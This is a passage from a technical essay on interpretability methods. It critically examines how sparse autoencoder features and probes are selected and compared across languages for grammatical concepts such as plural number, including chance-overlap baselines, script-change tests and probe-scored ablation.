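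Another method compares directions. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Gemma-2-2B to predict a token's first letter. For each letter, they picked the feature whose encoder direction had the highest cosine similarity with the probe's weights. The encoder direction determines when a feature fires, while vᵢ determines what it adds to the reconstruction, so this method measures something different from attribution patching. For most letters, one or two features stood out clearly, and one-feature sparse probing gave nearly identical results. The researchers concluded that any reasonable method would probably find the same features in these cases.

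First letters are an easier target than grammatical concepts because it is clear which words start with S. Even so, no SAE feature detected them as well as the probe did, so a probe's accuracy shouldn't be attributed to the feature it selects. Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on how often a feature fires, so a feature that never fires on Turkish text can be as similar to a Turkish probe as one that fires constantly. If several features together represent the plural, each may have only a modest similarity to the probe, and the method may miss them all.

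Tumurchuluun and colleagues combined two rankings to find English tense features in Llama-3.1-8B. They ranked features by their weights in probes trained on the SAE's feature activations, and separately by how closely their directions matched those of individual output tokens. The features that ranked highly in both corresponded to words such as "did", "does" and "will". Requiring a match with a token makes features easy to interpret, but it favours those tied to particular words. An abstract past-tense feature, which would be the best candidate for a cross-lingual one, might not resemble any single token. The researchers note that their method can also miss weaker valid features and keep spurious ones that both rankings favour.

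They therefore added a filter based on the model's output, which the probe logit does not measure. They scaled candidate features up and down while the model chose verb forms in 30 development prompts per tense, and kept only combinations that improved its accuracy. But each prompt changes accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, and some of the many combinations will improve it by chance. A separate test set of 500 prompts per tense guards against this.

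The simplest selection method, which needs no probe, is to average each feature's activation over examples with and without the value and rank features by the difference. In the sports example, the second feature would score zero if sports reports were equally common in both groups. *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025) uses such differences to find features for particular languages, comparing 1,000 English sentences per language with their translations. Averaging over many pairs removes accidental differences in content, but not differences that occur in most pairs. Minimal pairs largely avoid this problem, but they usually follow a few templates, so they may never activate a feature that fires on plural adjectives or in long sentences.

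Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared this kind of ranking with two based on probes. They mainly studied neurons in multilingual BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, using nine languages and 156 combinations of language, concept and layer. They separated the quality of a ranking from the quality of the probe that evaluates it. In many cases, one type of probe did better with randomly chosen neurons, or even with the lowest-ranked ones, than another type did with the neurons it ranked highest. A probe's high accuracy on the selected units is therefore weak evidence that the selection was good.

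Antverg and Belinkov then altered the top neurons and measured the effect on the model's predictions. The difference-of-means ranking was not the best for probing, but it found neurons that the model used more than those from either probe-based ranking. It was also the most consistent across languages, while one of the probe-based rankings rarely put the same neurons at the top in different languages. How much a model appears to share between languages therefore depends partly on the ranking method.

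Cutting the list at a fixed rank can exclude good candidates, whichever score is used. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested this by steering two models on tasks such as changing the sentiment of a text. In one experiment, they combined the 50 highest-ranked features with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of these mixed sets steered better than the original top 100. They also found low-ranked features whose directions closely matched a probe's, which they attribute to feature splitting. A plural feature ranked 40th for Turkish might therefore matter as much as one ranked 20th, but keeping only the top 32 would mean counting it as absent.

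### A probe that picks the wrong feature

Suppose a researcher trains a plural probe on 100 English sentences, half of which contain a plural noun. Feature P responds to plural nouns but also fires on some singular words for groups, such as "family". Feature Q responds to expressions of large quantity, such as "many" and "much". Most of the plural sentences contain such an expression, either by chance or because of the genre.

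| Feature | Fires in plural sentences | Fires in other sentences | Correct as a detector | Strength when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (plural nouns) | 45 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 85% | 2 |
| Q (large quantity) | 42 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 90% | 4 |

A one-feature probe selects Q because Q's predictions are correct more often than P's. Comparing differences in mean activation also selects Q, since the difference is 3.2 for Q and 1.4 for P. Attribution patching selects Q even if a full probe gives both directions a weight of 1, because setting Q to zero lowers the logit by 4 and setting P to zero lowers it by only 2. All three methods use the same unrepresentative sentences, so their agreement adds little evidence.

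The researcher can expose the mistake by varying quantity and number independently:

| Phrase | Plural noun? | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| many dogs | yes | fires | fires |
| the dogs | yes | fires | silent |
| much milk | no | silent | fires |
| the milk | no | silent | silent |

With equal numbers of each type, Q is right half the time, no better than guessing. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with a probe for politicians. If the negative examples are other people's names, the probe may find a neuron for politics in general, and if they are random words, it may find one for people. For the plural, the negative examples need to include singular nouns, quantity words without plurals, and non-plural words that end in *s*.

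This kind of error also occurs in practice. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examines features chosen because they are more active on reasoning than on other text. It inserts a few of the words associated with each feature into text that contains no reasoning, to see whether the words alone make the feature fire. It then tests the features that pass against counterexamples designed with the help of a language model. No feature met the paper's criteria for genuine reasoning in any setting it examined. The equivalent test for Q would be to insert "much" into sentences without plurals.

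### Checking a probe before trusting its choice

Feature Q would pass several of the usual checks on a probe, because they are designed to detect other faults. The first is class balance. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is often used for unbalanced data. It is useful when positive examples are rare, but for a sentence-level plural probe they may be the majority. If 93% of long sentences contain a plural, a probe that always answers "plural" gets an F1 score of 0.96. Averaging its accuracy on sentences with and without plurals gives 50%, which is no better than chance.

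A second check tests for memorisation. A probe with 4,096 weights and a constant can generally fit any labelling of up to 4,097 sentences, even a random one, and some treebanks have only 1,000, so accuracy on the training sentences is almost meaningless. Accuracy on new sentences can also mislead, because the probe may have learned separately that "dogs" is plural and that "houses" is plural.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test of how well a probe can memorise. They gave each English word a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared, and trained a probe to predict these labels. Since the labels follow no grammatical pattern, the probe can succeed only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. On activations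 from ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network was about as accurate on the real task, at 97.3%, but much better at memorising, at 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is too unlike language, because it gives every word a single label regardless of context. A lookup table can therefore solve it by memorising the training words and guessing the most common label for new ones. If 5% of the test words are new and that guess is wrong half the time, the table scores 97.5%. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes were given activations from a random model, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the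 probe. Comparing selectivity between languages is also risky. Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021), in *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, found the lowest selectivity in Afrikaans, the least inflected of their seven languages, and suggest that such languages may be easier to memorise. They also matched the random labels to the real frequencies, so that a label found on 4% of words had a 4% chance of being assigned to any given word.

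Control tasks remain in use. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) applies them to parts of speech, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as a way to interpret probe accuracy. To select features, a researcher could also rank them using a probe trained on random labels. A feature that reaches the top 32 in both rankings may be there because it is very active, not because it encodes grammar. Q would pass this check because it has a real association with the plural labels.

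Holding out word stems tests memorisation more directly. All forms of "dog" go into either the training set or the test set, so the probe can't classify "dogs" correctly by remembering it from training. Shapiro and colleagues recommend a similar comparison between words that occur in the training data and words that don't. A probe that extracts grammatical information should do about equally well on both. Q passes this check too, since "many" is just as common before nouns the probe has never seen.

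A probe is less likely to succeed by accident when it is tested on a language it wasn't trained on. A separate probe for each language, as in the study by Brinkmann and colleagues, can rely on cues specific to that language, but a probe trained on Spanish can't use Spanish endings to pass a test in Arabic. Shapiro and colleagues tested their probes for multilingual BERT on six languages that the probes hadn't been trained on. The probes recognised nouns well in those languages, but not adjectives. Such a failure may come from the model or from differences in the labels.

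This test can also catch Q in some languages. Q would still seem to work in German, where *viele Hunde* ("many dogs") has a plural noun, but not in Turkish, which normally leaves out the plural ending after *çok* ("many"), so *çok elma* ("many apples") counts as singular. A probe that relies on sentence length could pass in both languages unless the test sentences match in length.

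## Counting shared features and controlling for script and wording

A researcher can list the top 32 features for each language and look for features that appear on several lists. A feature that ranks high for the plural in both Spanish and Turkish is a candidate for a shared plural feature. But lists can also overlap because some features are active in almost any text, or because the languages share an alphabet. Overlap is therefore weak evidence of shared grammar without an estimate of how much these other causes would produce on their own.

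### The published overlaps

Brinkmann and colleagues measured overlap as intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index: the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It reached about 50% for some grammatical concepts. For two lists of 32 features, that means 21 or 22 are on both (21/43 is 49% and 22/42 is 52%). The overlap was greater for concepts that more languages mark, such as grammatical number. With a few exceptions, it was similar in the mostly English-trained Llama-3-8B and the more multilingual Aya-23-8B.

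The researchers also counted how many languages each feature was influential for. The counts roughly follow a power law, so most features matter for only a few languages and a small number matter for nearly all. Most concepts have several of these widely shared features, so feature 22860, which is on the list for all 15 gender languages, is not an isolated case.

Brinkmann and colleagues then compared different concepts and found that two grammatical values, such as plural and past tense, shared 13.9% of their multilingual features on average, with a spread of 10.7 points. Singular and masculine shared 40.6%, which they attribute to words that mark both at once, such as French *il* ("he"), which changes if either the number or the gender changes. This explanation also casts some doubt on the gender lists, because a feature for the singular could get onto the masculine list in every language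 that has such words and then look like a shared masculine feature. Checking whether feature 22860 also ranks high for the singular would help test this possibility.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

For their ablation experiments, Brinkmann and colleagues called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. This criterion is easy to meet, since a feature on only the Spanish and Portuguese lists qualifies, and it gets easier as the number of languages grows.

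Suppose that each of 15 languages has a list of 32 features chosen independently at random from the 32,768 in the dictionary. A feature then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being on any one list. Fifteen languages form 105 pairs, so the expected number of features on two or more lists is about 105 × (1/1,024)² × 32,768, or roughly 3.

This draw is unrealistic, because most features rarely fire and the ranking favours those that fire often and strongly. If all 15 lists instead draw on the same 300 commonly active features, each of these has a 10.7% chance (32/300) of being on a given list. It has an 18.4% chance (0.893¹⁵) of being on none of the 15 and a 33.0% chance of being on exactly one. The remaining 48.6%, about 146 features, are on two or more lists, even though the languages still share no grammar.

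| Expected by chance, 15 lists of 32 | Drawn from 32,768 features | Drawn from 300 features |
|---|---|---|
| Features on at least one list | 477 | 245 |
| Features on two or more lists | 3 | 146 |
| Share of listed features on two or more | 0.7% | 60% |
| Features on six or more lists | 0 | 1 |
| Overlap between two lists | 0.05% | 6% |

A single pair of languages with a 50% overlap shares at least 21 features, so the published two-language counts for such concepts are higher than a random draw from the whole dictionary would produce. They may not be higher than a random draw from 300 features would produce, since 60% of the listed features would then count as multilingual. The 50% overlap is higher than either draw would produce, since the draw from 300 gives only 6%. A feature on all 15 lists is also very unlikely under either draw, with less than a one in a billion chance of occurring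 in the draw from 300.

The two-language count also depends on how many languages mark the concept. In the draw from 300 features, the share that counts as multilingual rises from 26% with six languages to 60% with 15 and 78% with 23, while the overlap between any two lists stays at 6%. A comparison of grammatical number with a rarer concept should therefore use pairwise overlap or include equally many languages for each concept.

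### Better baselines than a random draw

Random draws can produce an overlap of 50% if the pool is small enough. Two random lists of 32 drawn from 48 features share 21.3 on average. The pool could effectively be that small because features don't have equal chances of being listed. A few dozen features that are strongly active in every language could fill most of each list.

*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* reports a baseline overlap of 13% between the features that fire on an English sentence and those that fire on an unrelated Russian one. This is more than 200 times the overlap expected if features were drawn uniformly at random. The paper's SAEs for Gemma-3-27B have 16,384 features, and only about 10 to 20 of them fire on a typical token, so two random sets of 15 features would have an expected overlap of 0.05%.

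An older study of neurons, *Same Neurons, Different Languages* (Stańczak, Ponti and colleagues, 2022), did test its overlaps for significance. It looked for the 50 neurons most informative about each grammatical concept in up to 43 languages, using multilingual BERT and two sizes of a similar model, XLM-R. On average, two languages shared about 10 of their top 50 neurons (20%). Random selection would give about 3 in multilingual BERT, which has 768 neurons per layer.

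For each pair of languages, they estimated how likely random sets were to overlap at least as much as the real ones. With 666 pairs for number, a 5% threshold would produce about 33 false positives if nothing were shared. They therefore applied a correction that keeps the chance of any false positive at 5% or less. The table shows the share of pairs that remained significant.

| Concept | Pairs of languages | Multilingual BERT | XLM-R base | XLM-R large |
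|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 666 | 40% | 51% | 74% |
| Gender | 378 | 15% | 32% | 19% |
| Case | 300 | 10% | 18% | 17% |
| Tense | 325 | 8% | 23% | 12% |

Significant overlap was most common for number, while most language pairs showed none for tense, case or gender. The correction was strict, so some of those pairs may share neurons to a lesser degree. Languages in the same genus (a close grouping, such as Baltic) tended to share more neurons than unrelated ones, and concepts with more values generally had less overlap. However, Stańczak and colleagues compared their lists with a random draw in which every neuron was equally likely, so a neuron that helps to predict almost any label would make the overlap significant without having much to do with number.

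Shuffled labels give a stricter baseline. The researcher randomly reassigns the plural labels among the Spanish sentences, fits a new probe, ranks the features again and keeps the top 32. The researcher then does the same for Turkish, compares the two lists, and repeats the procedure many times. Because the shuffled labels no longer track grammatical number, the overlap between these lists estimates the contribution of features that are simply very active. If the real lists overlap by 45% and the shuffled ones by 35%, only the 10-point difference is evidence of a shared concept. Shuffling only among sentences of similar length is better still. Longer sentences then remain more likely to carry the plural label, so the baseline also includes features that track length.

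A probe trained on shuffled labels is an imperfect control because it has nothing real to learn, so its weights may be spread more widely than those of a real probe. A probe for a different concept avoids this problem. The researcher can compare the Spanish plural list with the Turkish past-tense list, and then with the Turkish plural list. Both comparisons involve real concepts and the same two languages, but only the second can reveal shared plural features. The unrelated concept should rarely be marked on the same words as the concept being tested. Singular and masculine would make a poor pair because they often occur on the same word.

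The 13.9% average overlap between concepts that Brinkmann and colleagues report partly does this. But they calculated it from the pooled multilingual features of each grammatical value, not by comparing one language's list with another's, so subtracting it from 50% would be a mistake. It does suggest that most multilingual features are not simply active for everything, since the average would then be much higher.

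### Measuring how evenly a feature fires

Another approach doesn't use grammatical labels or top-32 lists at all. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which measures how evenly a unit fires across languages. For each language k, let pₖ be the share of tokens on which the unit fires. Dividing each pₖ by the sum over all languages gives qₖ, and then

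LAPE = −Σₖ qₖ ln qₖ

Language activation probability entropy (LAPE) is 0 if a unit fires in only one language. It is highest when the unit fires equally often in all of them, reaching ln 4, or 1.39, for four languages. Tang and colleagues classified the 1% of neurons with the lowest LAPE as language-specific. They also required each neuron to fire on a minimum share of tokens in at least one language, which was 51.5% for the largest Llama 2 model.

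A high LAPE does not show that a feature represents anything grammatical, as these invented firing rates illustrate:

| Feature | English | Spanish | Turkish | Arabic | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commas | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.39 |
| Plural words | 8% | 16% | 4% | 4% | 1.21 |
| Spanish articles | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The comma feature gets the highest possible LAPE score. The plural feature gets a lower one even if it works perfectly in all four languages, because Spanish also marks the plural on articles and adjectives, and Turkish often leaves the plural unmarked. Ranking features by LAPE would therefore put punctuation ahead of the concept the researcher is looking for.

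SAE features fire much less often than neurons, so the method needs different thresholds. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* considers only features that fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of examples in one or more languages. It assigns a feature to every language in which the feature's firing rate is at least half of its highest rate. Of about two million features in Llama 3.2 1B, 540 belong to one language and 503 to several. The plural feature above would fall below the 10% floor in English, Turkish and Arabic, and would enter the analysis only because it also fires on Spanish adjectives and articles. The count of 503 is therefore a poor guide to how many grammatical features a model shares across languages.

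Features classified as specific to one language can also activate on others. One feature that the paper classifies as Turkish also activates on verb endings common to Romance languages, and a "Japanese" feature activates strongly on Bulgarian morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words. Discarding all "language-specific" features before searching for cross-lingual grammar could therefore remove useful candidates.

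LAPE also ignores how strongly a unit fires. A feature that fires on 5% of tokens in both English and Turkish looks evenly shared, even if its typical strength is 10 in English and 1 in Turkish. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) raises this objection about neurons. It draws a curve of activation values for each language and measures the area that two curves share. That would detect the difference in this example, but not whether the feature responds to plurals or commas.

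### Precision and recall for each language

To find that out, the researcher has to return to the grammatical labels and report the feature's precision and recall in each language. The following figures are invented, with 1,000 plural and 1,000 singular nouns in each language:

| Language | Fires on plural nouns | Fires on singular nouns | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 900 | 30 | 90% | 97% |
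| Turkish | 450 | 20 | 45% | 96% |
| Arabic | 700 | 300 | 70% | 70% |

This feature could easily be on the top-32 lists of all three languages, so it would be counted as shared. The table shows that it detects plurals well in English, misses more than half of them in Turkish, and is unreliable in Arabic. If the researcher had required at least 80% precision and recall beforehand, the feature would pass only in English. A feature that fires on commas would have a recall of about zero in all three languages, and one that fires on every noun would have perfect recall but only 50% precision.

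The two kinds of error also suggest different follow-up checks. The missed Turkish plurals may be a case of feature splitting. The false alarms in Arabic could be collective nouns such as *shajar* ("trees"), which are grammatically singular. If so, the feature may be tracking the meaning "more than one".

Precision depends on how common plurals are in the test data. If the Arabic sample had 3,000 singular nouns and the feature still fired on 30% of them, precision would drop from 70% to 44% even though the feature had not changed. Comparisons between languages should therefore use samples with the same proportion of plurals, or also report the share of singular nouns on which the feature fires.

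### Changing the script and keeping the words

A feature can have good precision and recall in several languages only because those languages write the plural in similar ways. A more direct check is to change the written form of a sentence while keeping its content, though studies that have done this appear to disagree.

Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, used a standard transliteration program to convert sentences in languages such as Hindi and Chinese into Latin letters. They then used LAPE to select language-associated neurons and SAE features separately for the original and romanized text. The two selections overlapped very little, with a Jaccard index typically below 0.3. Only Spanish, which already uses Latin letters, had a higher overlap. The features selected for romanized text also barely overlapped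 with those for English, so the model was not simply processing romanized text as English.

Small spelling changes had a similar effect, with the same romanized Hindi text producing largely separate selections with and without accents and dots. In Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap between neurons for original and romanized text rose to about 0.3 in the middle layers, but the overlap between SAE features stayed low throughout. Verma and colleagues found the same separation in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which understood the romanized text better.

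Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Chinese, Japanese and Thai, the overlap between the features selected before and after shuffling often exceeded 0.7. The selected features evidently depend more on which characters and words occur than on sentence structure.

Serbian allows a cleaner test because a program can convert text between its two native scripts, Latin and Cyrillic, without loss. Karne (2026), in *One Language, Two Scripts*, chose it over Hindi and Urdu, which are similar languages in different scripts but also differ in vocabulary. Karne compared all the features that fired on the last token of a sentence in five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Features from the same sentence in the two scripts had an average overlap of 0.58, compared with 0.28 for unrelated Serbian sentences in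 different scripts and 0.19 for unrelated Serbian and English sentences.

Rewording a sentence in the same alphabet changed the features slightly more than switching alphabets did, leaving an overlap of about 0.54. Overlap between the alphabets rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while the baseline for unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. But this study covered only 30 sets of sentences and three or four layers per model.

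The same researcher's *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* expanded the design to 300 sentences and every layer of Gemma-3-27B. Native speakers checked the paraphrases in English, Serbian and Russian. The unrelated baseline sentences were within three words of the original's length.

| What changes | Comparison | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters | 0.73 |
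| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic letters | 0.50 |
| Alphabet, wording and language | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |
| Everything, including the meaning | English sentence and unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 |

The difference between 0.39 and 0.13 is the part of the overlap that depends on shared meaning. For two sets of 15 active features, this means about 8 features in common instead of 3 or 4. The overlap peaked at 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and declined towards the output.

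### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different features. Verma and colleagues kept only features that fire mainly for one language or a few, which tends to exclude features for meaning or grammar that many languages share. Karne counted all active features. The same model could support both findings. Suppose that 15 features fire on a sentence in each script, of which the same 12 represent its content in both and 3 are specific to the script. The overlap is then 12/18, or 0.67, among all active features, but 0/6 among the script-specific ones.

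Few people write Hindi the way a transliteration program does. Converting the Hindi word for "time" letter by letter gives *samaya*, while people who type Hindi in Latin letters write *samay*. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* points out that machine romanization therefore changes both the script and how natural the text is, while ordinary Serbian writing uses both scripts. The larger models understand romanized text better, which suggests that unfamiliarity isn't the whole explanation, but a model can understand a spelling it has rarely seen.

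Hindi and Arabic are also commonly written in romanized form. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) compared these forms with the native scripts in Llama-3.1-8B, without using an SAE. A probe could barely tell the two scripts apart in early layers but did so almost perfectly in later ones. Adding a single direction to the activations at each layer switched the output's script and left its meaning largely intact. A direction averaged from Hindi and Arabic also switched output in Russian, Greek, Thai and other languages to Latin script in most cases. These results fit the toy example above, in which a few script-bound features accompany content features, but they don't show how an SAE would divide script and content into features.

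The studies also used different models, languages and positions within the network. A researcher could separate the explanations by applying LAPE to the two forms of Serbian and comparing all active features for natural and machine-made romanized Hindi. If the features selected for the two forms of Serbian also barely overlapped, the choice of features would explain most of the disagreement. If natural romanized Hindi overlapped much more with the native script than the machine-made version did, naturalness would matter as well.

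When all active features are compared, a low overlap between two languages may reflect a difference in how many features are active. *Inside Tiny Aya*, Cohere Labs' analysis of a model built for more than 70 languages, found that about 645 SAE features fire on an average Irish token but only about 90 on a Gujarati one. Even if all 90 also fired in Irish, the Jaccard overlap would be only 90/645, or 14%. Reporting the share of the smaller set that the larger one contains, which would be 100% in this example, makes the effect of set size visible.

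### When a feature's description fails in another language

High overlap between sets of features can hide failures of individual features. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* tested this for automatically written descriptions. It selected features that fired on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose descriptions named a topic, such as "Olympic athletes", then measured how often they failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

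| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian translation | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as reworded English. This is the largest gap, partly because the English miss rate fell by half between layers 16 and 53. The Serbian rate was about twice the Russian rate. The selection also favours English and Russian, because every feature had already fired on one English and one Russian version of the sentence. The paper therefore treats the gap between languages as an upper bound.

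This bias does not affect the comparison between the two Serbian alphabets. At layer 16 they had almost the same miss rate, but at layer 53 the rate was 1.35 times as high for Cyrillic as for Latin. The wording is identical, so the difference must come from the script. The paper suggests that training data is the cause but doesn't test this directly. Its evidence is that Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of a large web collection, compared with 6 to 7% for Russian, and that one estimate puts Latin letters at about 70% of Serbian usage.

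Two different language models wrote descriptions that gave nearly the same ratios, so a better description-writer working from the same examples is unlikely to solve the problem. But the test covers only the last token of each sentence, so some features counted as misses may have fired earlier. For example, a feature for Olympic athletes might have fired on the word for "Olympic" earlier in the Serbian sentence.

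In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, a language model used feature descriptions to predict whether a feature would fire, with 85% precision and 64% recall. The descriptions are based on each feature's strongest examples, which often come from one or a few languages, so the descriptions easily miss weaker activations in other languages.

### Controls for a grammatical concept

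These experiments mostly concern what a sentence is about. They can't be reused for grammar without changes, because two sentences with the same meaning may have different grammar. "All the dogs barked" and "Every dog barked" mean nearly the same thing, but only the first has a plural noun. A native speaker who checks only the meaning would accept the second as a paraphrase of the first, so the speaker also has to check that the grammatical value is unchanged.

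The overlap between whole feature sets is also too coarse a measure, because it can stay high when the feature being tested fails. Suppose a researcher is testing a plural feature. If 15 features fire on a sentence in Latin letters and all but the plural feature also fire on it in Cyrillic, the overlap is still 14/15, or 93%. The researcher has to choose the feature beforehand and track it through each change of script or wording.

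For a feature that supposedly marks plural nouns, a set of tests could look like this:

| Change | From | To | A plural-noun feature should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | *psi laju* (Serbian, "the dogs bark") | *пси лају* | fire on both nouns |
| Wording | the dogs bark | the hounds are barking | fire on both nouns |
| Number | the dogs bark | the dog barks | fire only on the first noun |
| Language | the dogs bark | *köpekler havlıyor* (Turkish) | fire on both nouns |
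| Marking | three dogs | *üç köpek* (Turkish, "three dogs") | fire only on the first noun |

The test must compare singular and plural nouns, because a feature for dogs would pass the alphabet and language tests. The last row separates the plural ending from the meaning "more than one". If a feature fires on *köpek* in that row, where the noun has no plural ending, it may represent quantity rather than grammatical plural. Each row needs many different nouns, including some that were absent from the data used to select the feature, and researchers should report precision and recall for each form.

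Activations should come from the noun itself, or from its last token if the tokenizer splits it. Karne measured at the end of the sentence, where the model may no longer represent each noun's number separately. The tokenizer may split *psi* and *пси* differently, so it is worth checking whether misses are more common among nouns with more tokens.

The model should pass the same Serbian agreement test in Latin and Cyrillic script before the two are compared. If it can't choose the right verb for a plural subject in Cyrillic, a plural feature that stays inactive there may reflect the model's poor Serbian rather than dependence on the script. Romanized Hindi written by people is a better second case than Hindi romanized by a program.

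Word-shuffling tests need more care when the feature is grammatical. "Dogs" is plural wherever it stands, so a plural-noun feature should usually still activate after shuffling, and this wouldn't show that it tracks only spelling. Shuffling should often disrupt a feature for grammatical subjects in English, because English mainly marks the subject by its position. In Turkish, a case ending can identify a specific object in any position, so a feature for that case could still activate.

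Passing the alphabet test alone supports only a claim about Serbian. A feature that fires on *psi* and *пси* but never on English *dogs* or Turkish *köpekler* would be independent of script but still specific to one language.

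## Ablation scored by a probe

Overlapping lists show that probes for different languages share features, but not how much the probes depend on them. To test this, Brinkmann and colleagues deleted the shared features from the model's activations and ran the same probes on the result. This is a probe-scored test, meaning that researchers judge the intervention by what a probe then predicts.

### The deletions and their results

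For each sentence, the researcher runs the model up to layer 16, subtracts the chosen features from every token's activation, and adds up the activations as before. The researcher then compares the probe's accuracy on these altered sums with its accuracy on the original sums.

Brinkmann and colleagues did this with three sets of features. The first set is the monolingual features, which are on only one language's list, and the second is all the multilingual features, which are on at least two. The third is the "massively multilingual" quarter of the second set, which they picked by ranking the features by how many languages they matter for and the average strength of their effect.

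For Llama 3, the probes' average performance fell to 61% without any of the multilingual features and to 64% without the top quarter of them. Deleting only that quarter did almost as much damage as deleting them all, so Brinkmann and colleagues concluded that the most widely shared features explain most of the probes' behaviour. They give no number in the text for deleting the monolingual features, but their conclusion implies that this did less harm. In the January 2025 version, they reported 67% without the top quarter and had no monolingual condition.

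The abstract describes the probe's 61% accuracy after deletion as "near-chance". The text alone doesn't support this description, because it states neither the chance level nor the share of sentences in each class, and the accuracy before deletion appears only as a bar in a chart. If half the sentences contain a plural, guessing gives 50%, and 61% is clearly better. If 60% contain one, a probe that always answers "plural" scores 60%, so 61% is close to chance. If 85% do, the same probe scores 85%, and 61% is far worse.

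The averages also don't show whether the effect was similar in every language. The average would still be 61% if accuracy fell to 52% in twelve languages and stayed at 97% in three. Supporting the claim that the shared features matter to all the probes requires each language's accuracy before and after deletion, along with its class balance.

### Why the result is partly circular

A probe's logit is a sum, so deleting a feature subtracts that feature's contribution. For example, a sentence's plural logit of 2.0 might consist of a constant bias of −1 and contributions of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 from features A, B and C.

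| Deleted | What remains | Logit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | −1 + 1.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 | 2.0 | plural |
| A | −1 + 1.0 + 0.5 | 0.5 | plural |
| A and B | −1 + 0.5 | −0.5 | no plural |
| A, B and C | −1 | −1.0 | no plural |

Attribution patching ranks A and B highest because they contribute most to this logit. Deleting them removes those contributions, and the prediction flips. This result is expected, because the researcher chose the features for their effect on the probe. The SAE and the probe both work on the output of layer 16, so no part of the model runs between the edit and the probe's reading.

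If every feature in the set has a large effect on at least two of the probes, deleting the set will very probably harm the probes on average, whatever the features represent. The quantity feature Q from the earlier example, which fires on "many" and "much", would pass this test as easily as a real plural feature. The harm isn't guaranteed, because two deleted features with contributions of 1.5 and −1.5 cancel out, and a Turkish probe also loses features that got into the set through the Spanish and French lists alone.

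A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that the information is gone. Suppose sentences without a plural activate none of the three features, so their logit is always −1. Deleting A and B leaves sentences with a plural at −0.5 and the others at −1. The probe now answers "no plural" every time, which gives 50% accuracy if the classes are equal in size. But the logits still separate the two groups perfectly, so raising the constant from −1 to −0.25 gives logits of 0.25 and −0.25 and returns accuracy to 100%.

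Accuracy is also a poor measure of the relative importance of features. In the table, deleting C after A and B changes no prediction, although C contributes 0.5 to the logit. This may explain part of the small gap between 64% and 61%. Once the top quarter is missing, many probes may already give the same answer for nearly every sentence, so deleting the other three quarters can't lower their accuracy much. The average change in the logit would measure what those features contribute.

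### What the deletion does establish

The test does indicate how a probe's evidence is distributed. A probe with 4,096 weights could combine small amounts of evidence from thousands of features, or from the reconstruction error, in which case deleting a limited set of features would hardly affect it. For a value that all 23 languages mark, at most 368 features, about 1% of the dictionary, can be on two or more of the lists of 32. If deleting so few features brings the probes down to 61%, the probes depend heavily on a small part of the activation.

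The probes' decisions also depend more on the shared features than on the unshared ones. This result is informative, but the comparison favours the shared features. Suppose 26 of the 32 features on the Turkish list are also on another language's list. Deleting the shared features then removes 26 of the Turkish probe's strongest features, while deleting the unshared ones removes only six. The unshared set also contains many features from other languages' lists, but these probably have little effect on the Turkish probe. To find out whether a shared feature matters more than an unshared one, the researcher would have to delete six of each, with similar strengths.

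The top quarter has another advantage because Brinkmann and colleagues ranked the features partly by the strength of their effect. Choosing the quarter only by the number of languages would better test whether the most widely shared features are also the most important.

### Reading the result as a fact about the model

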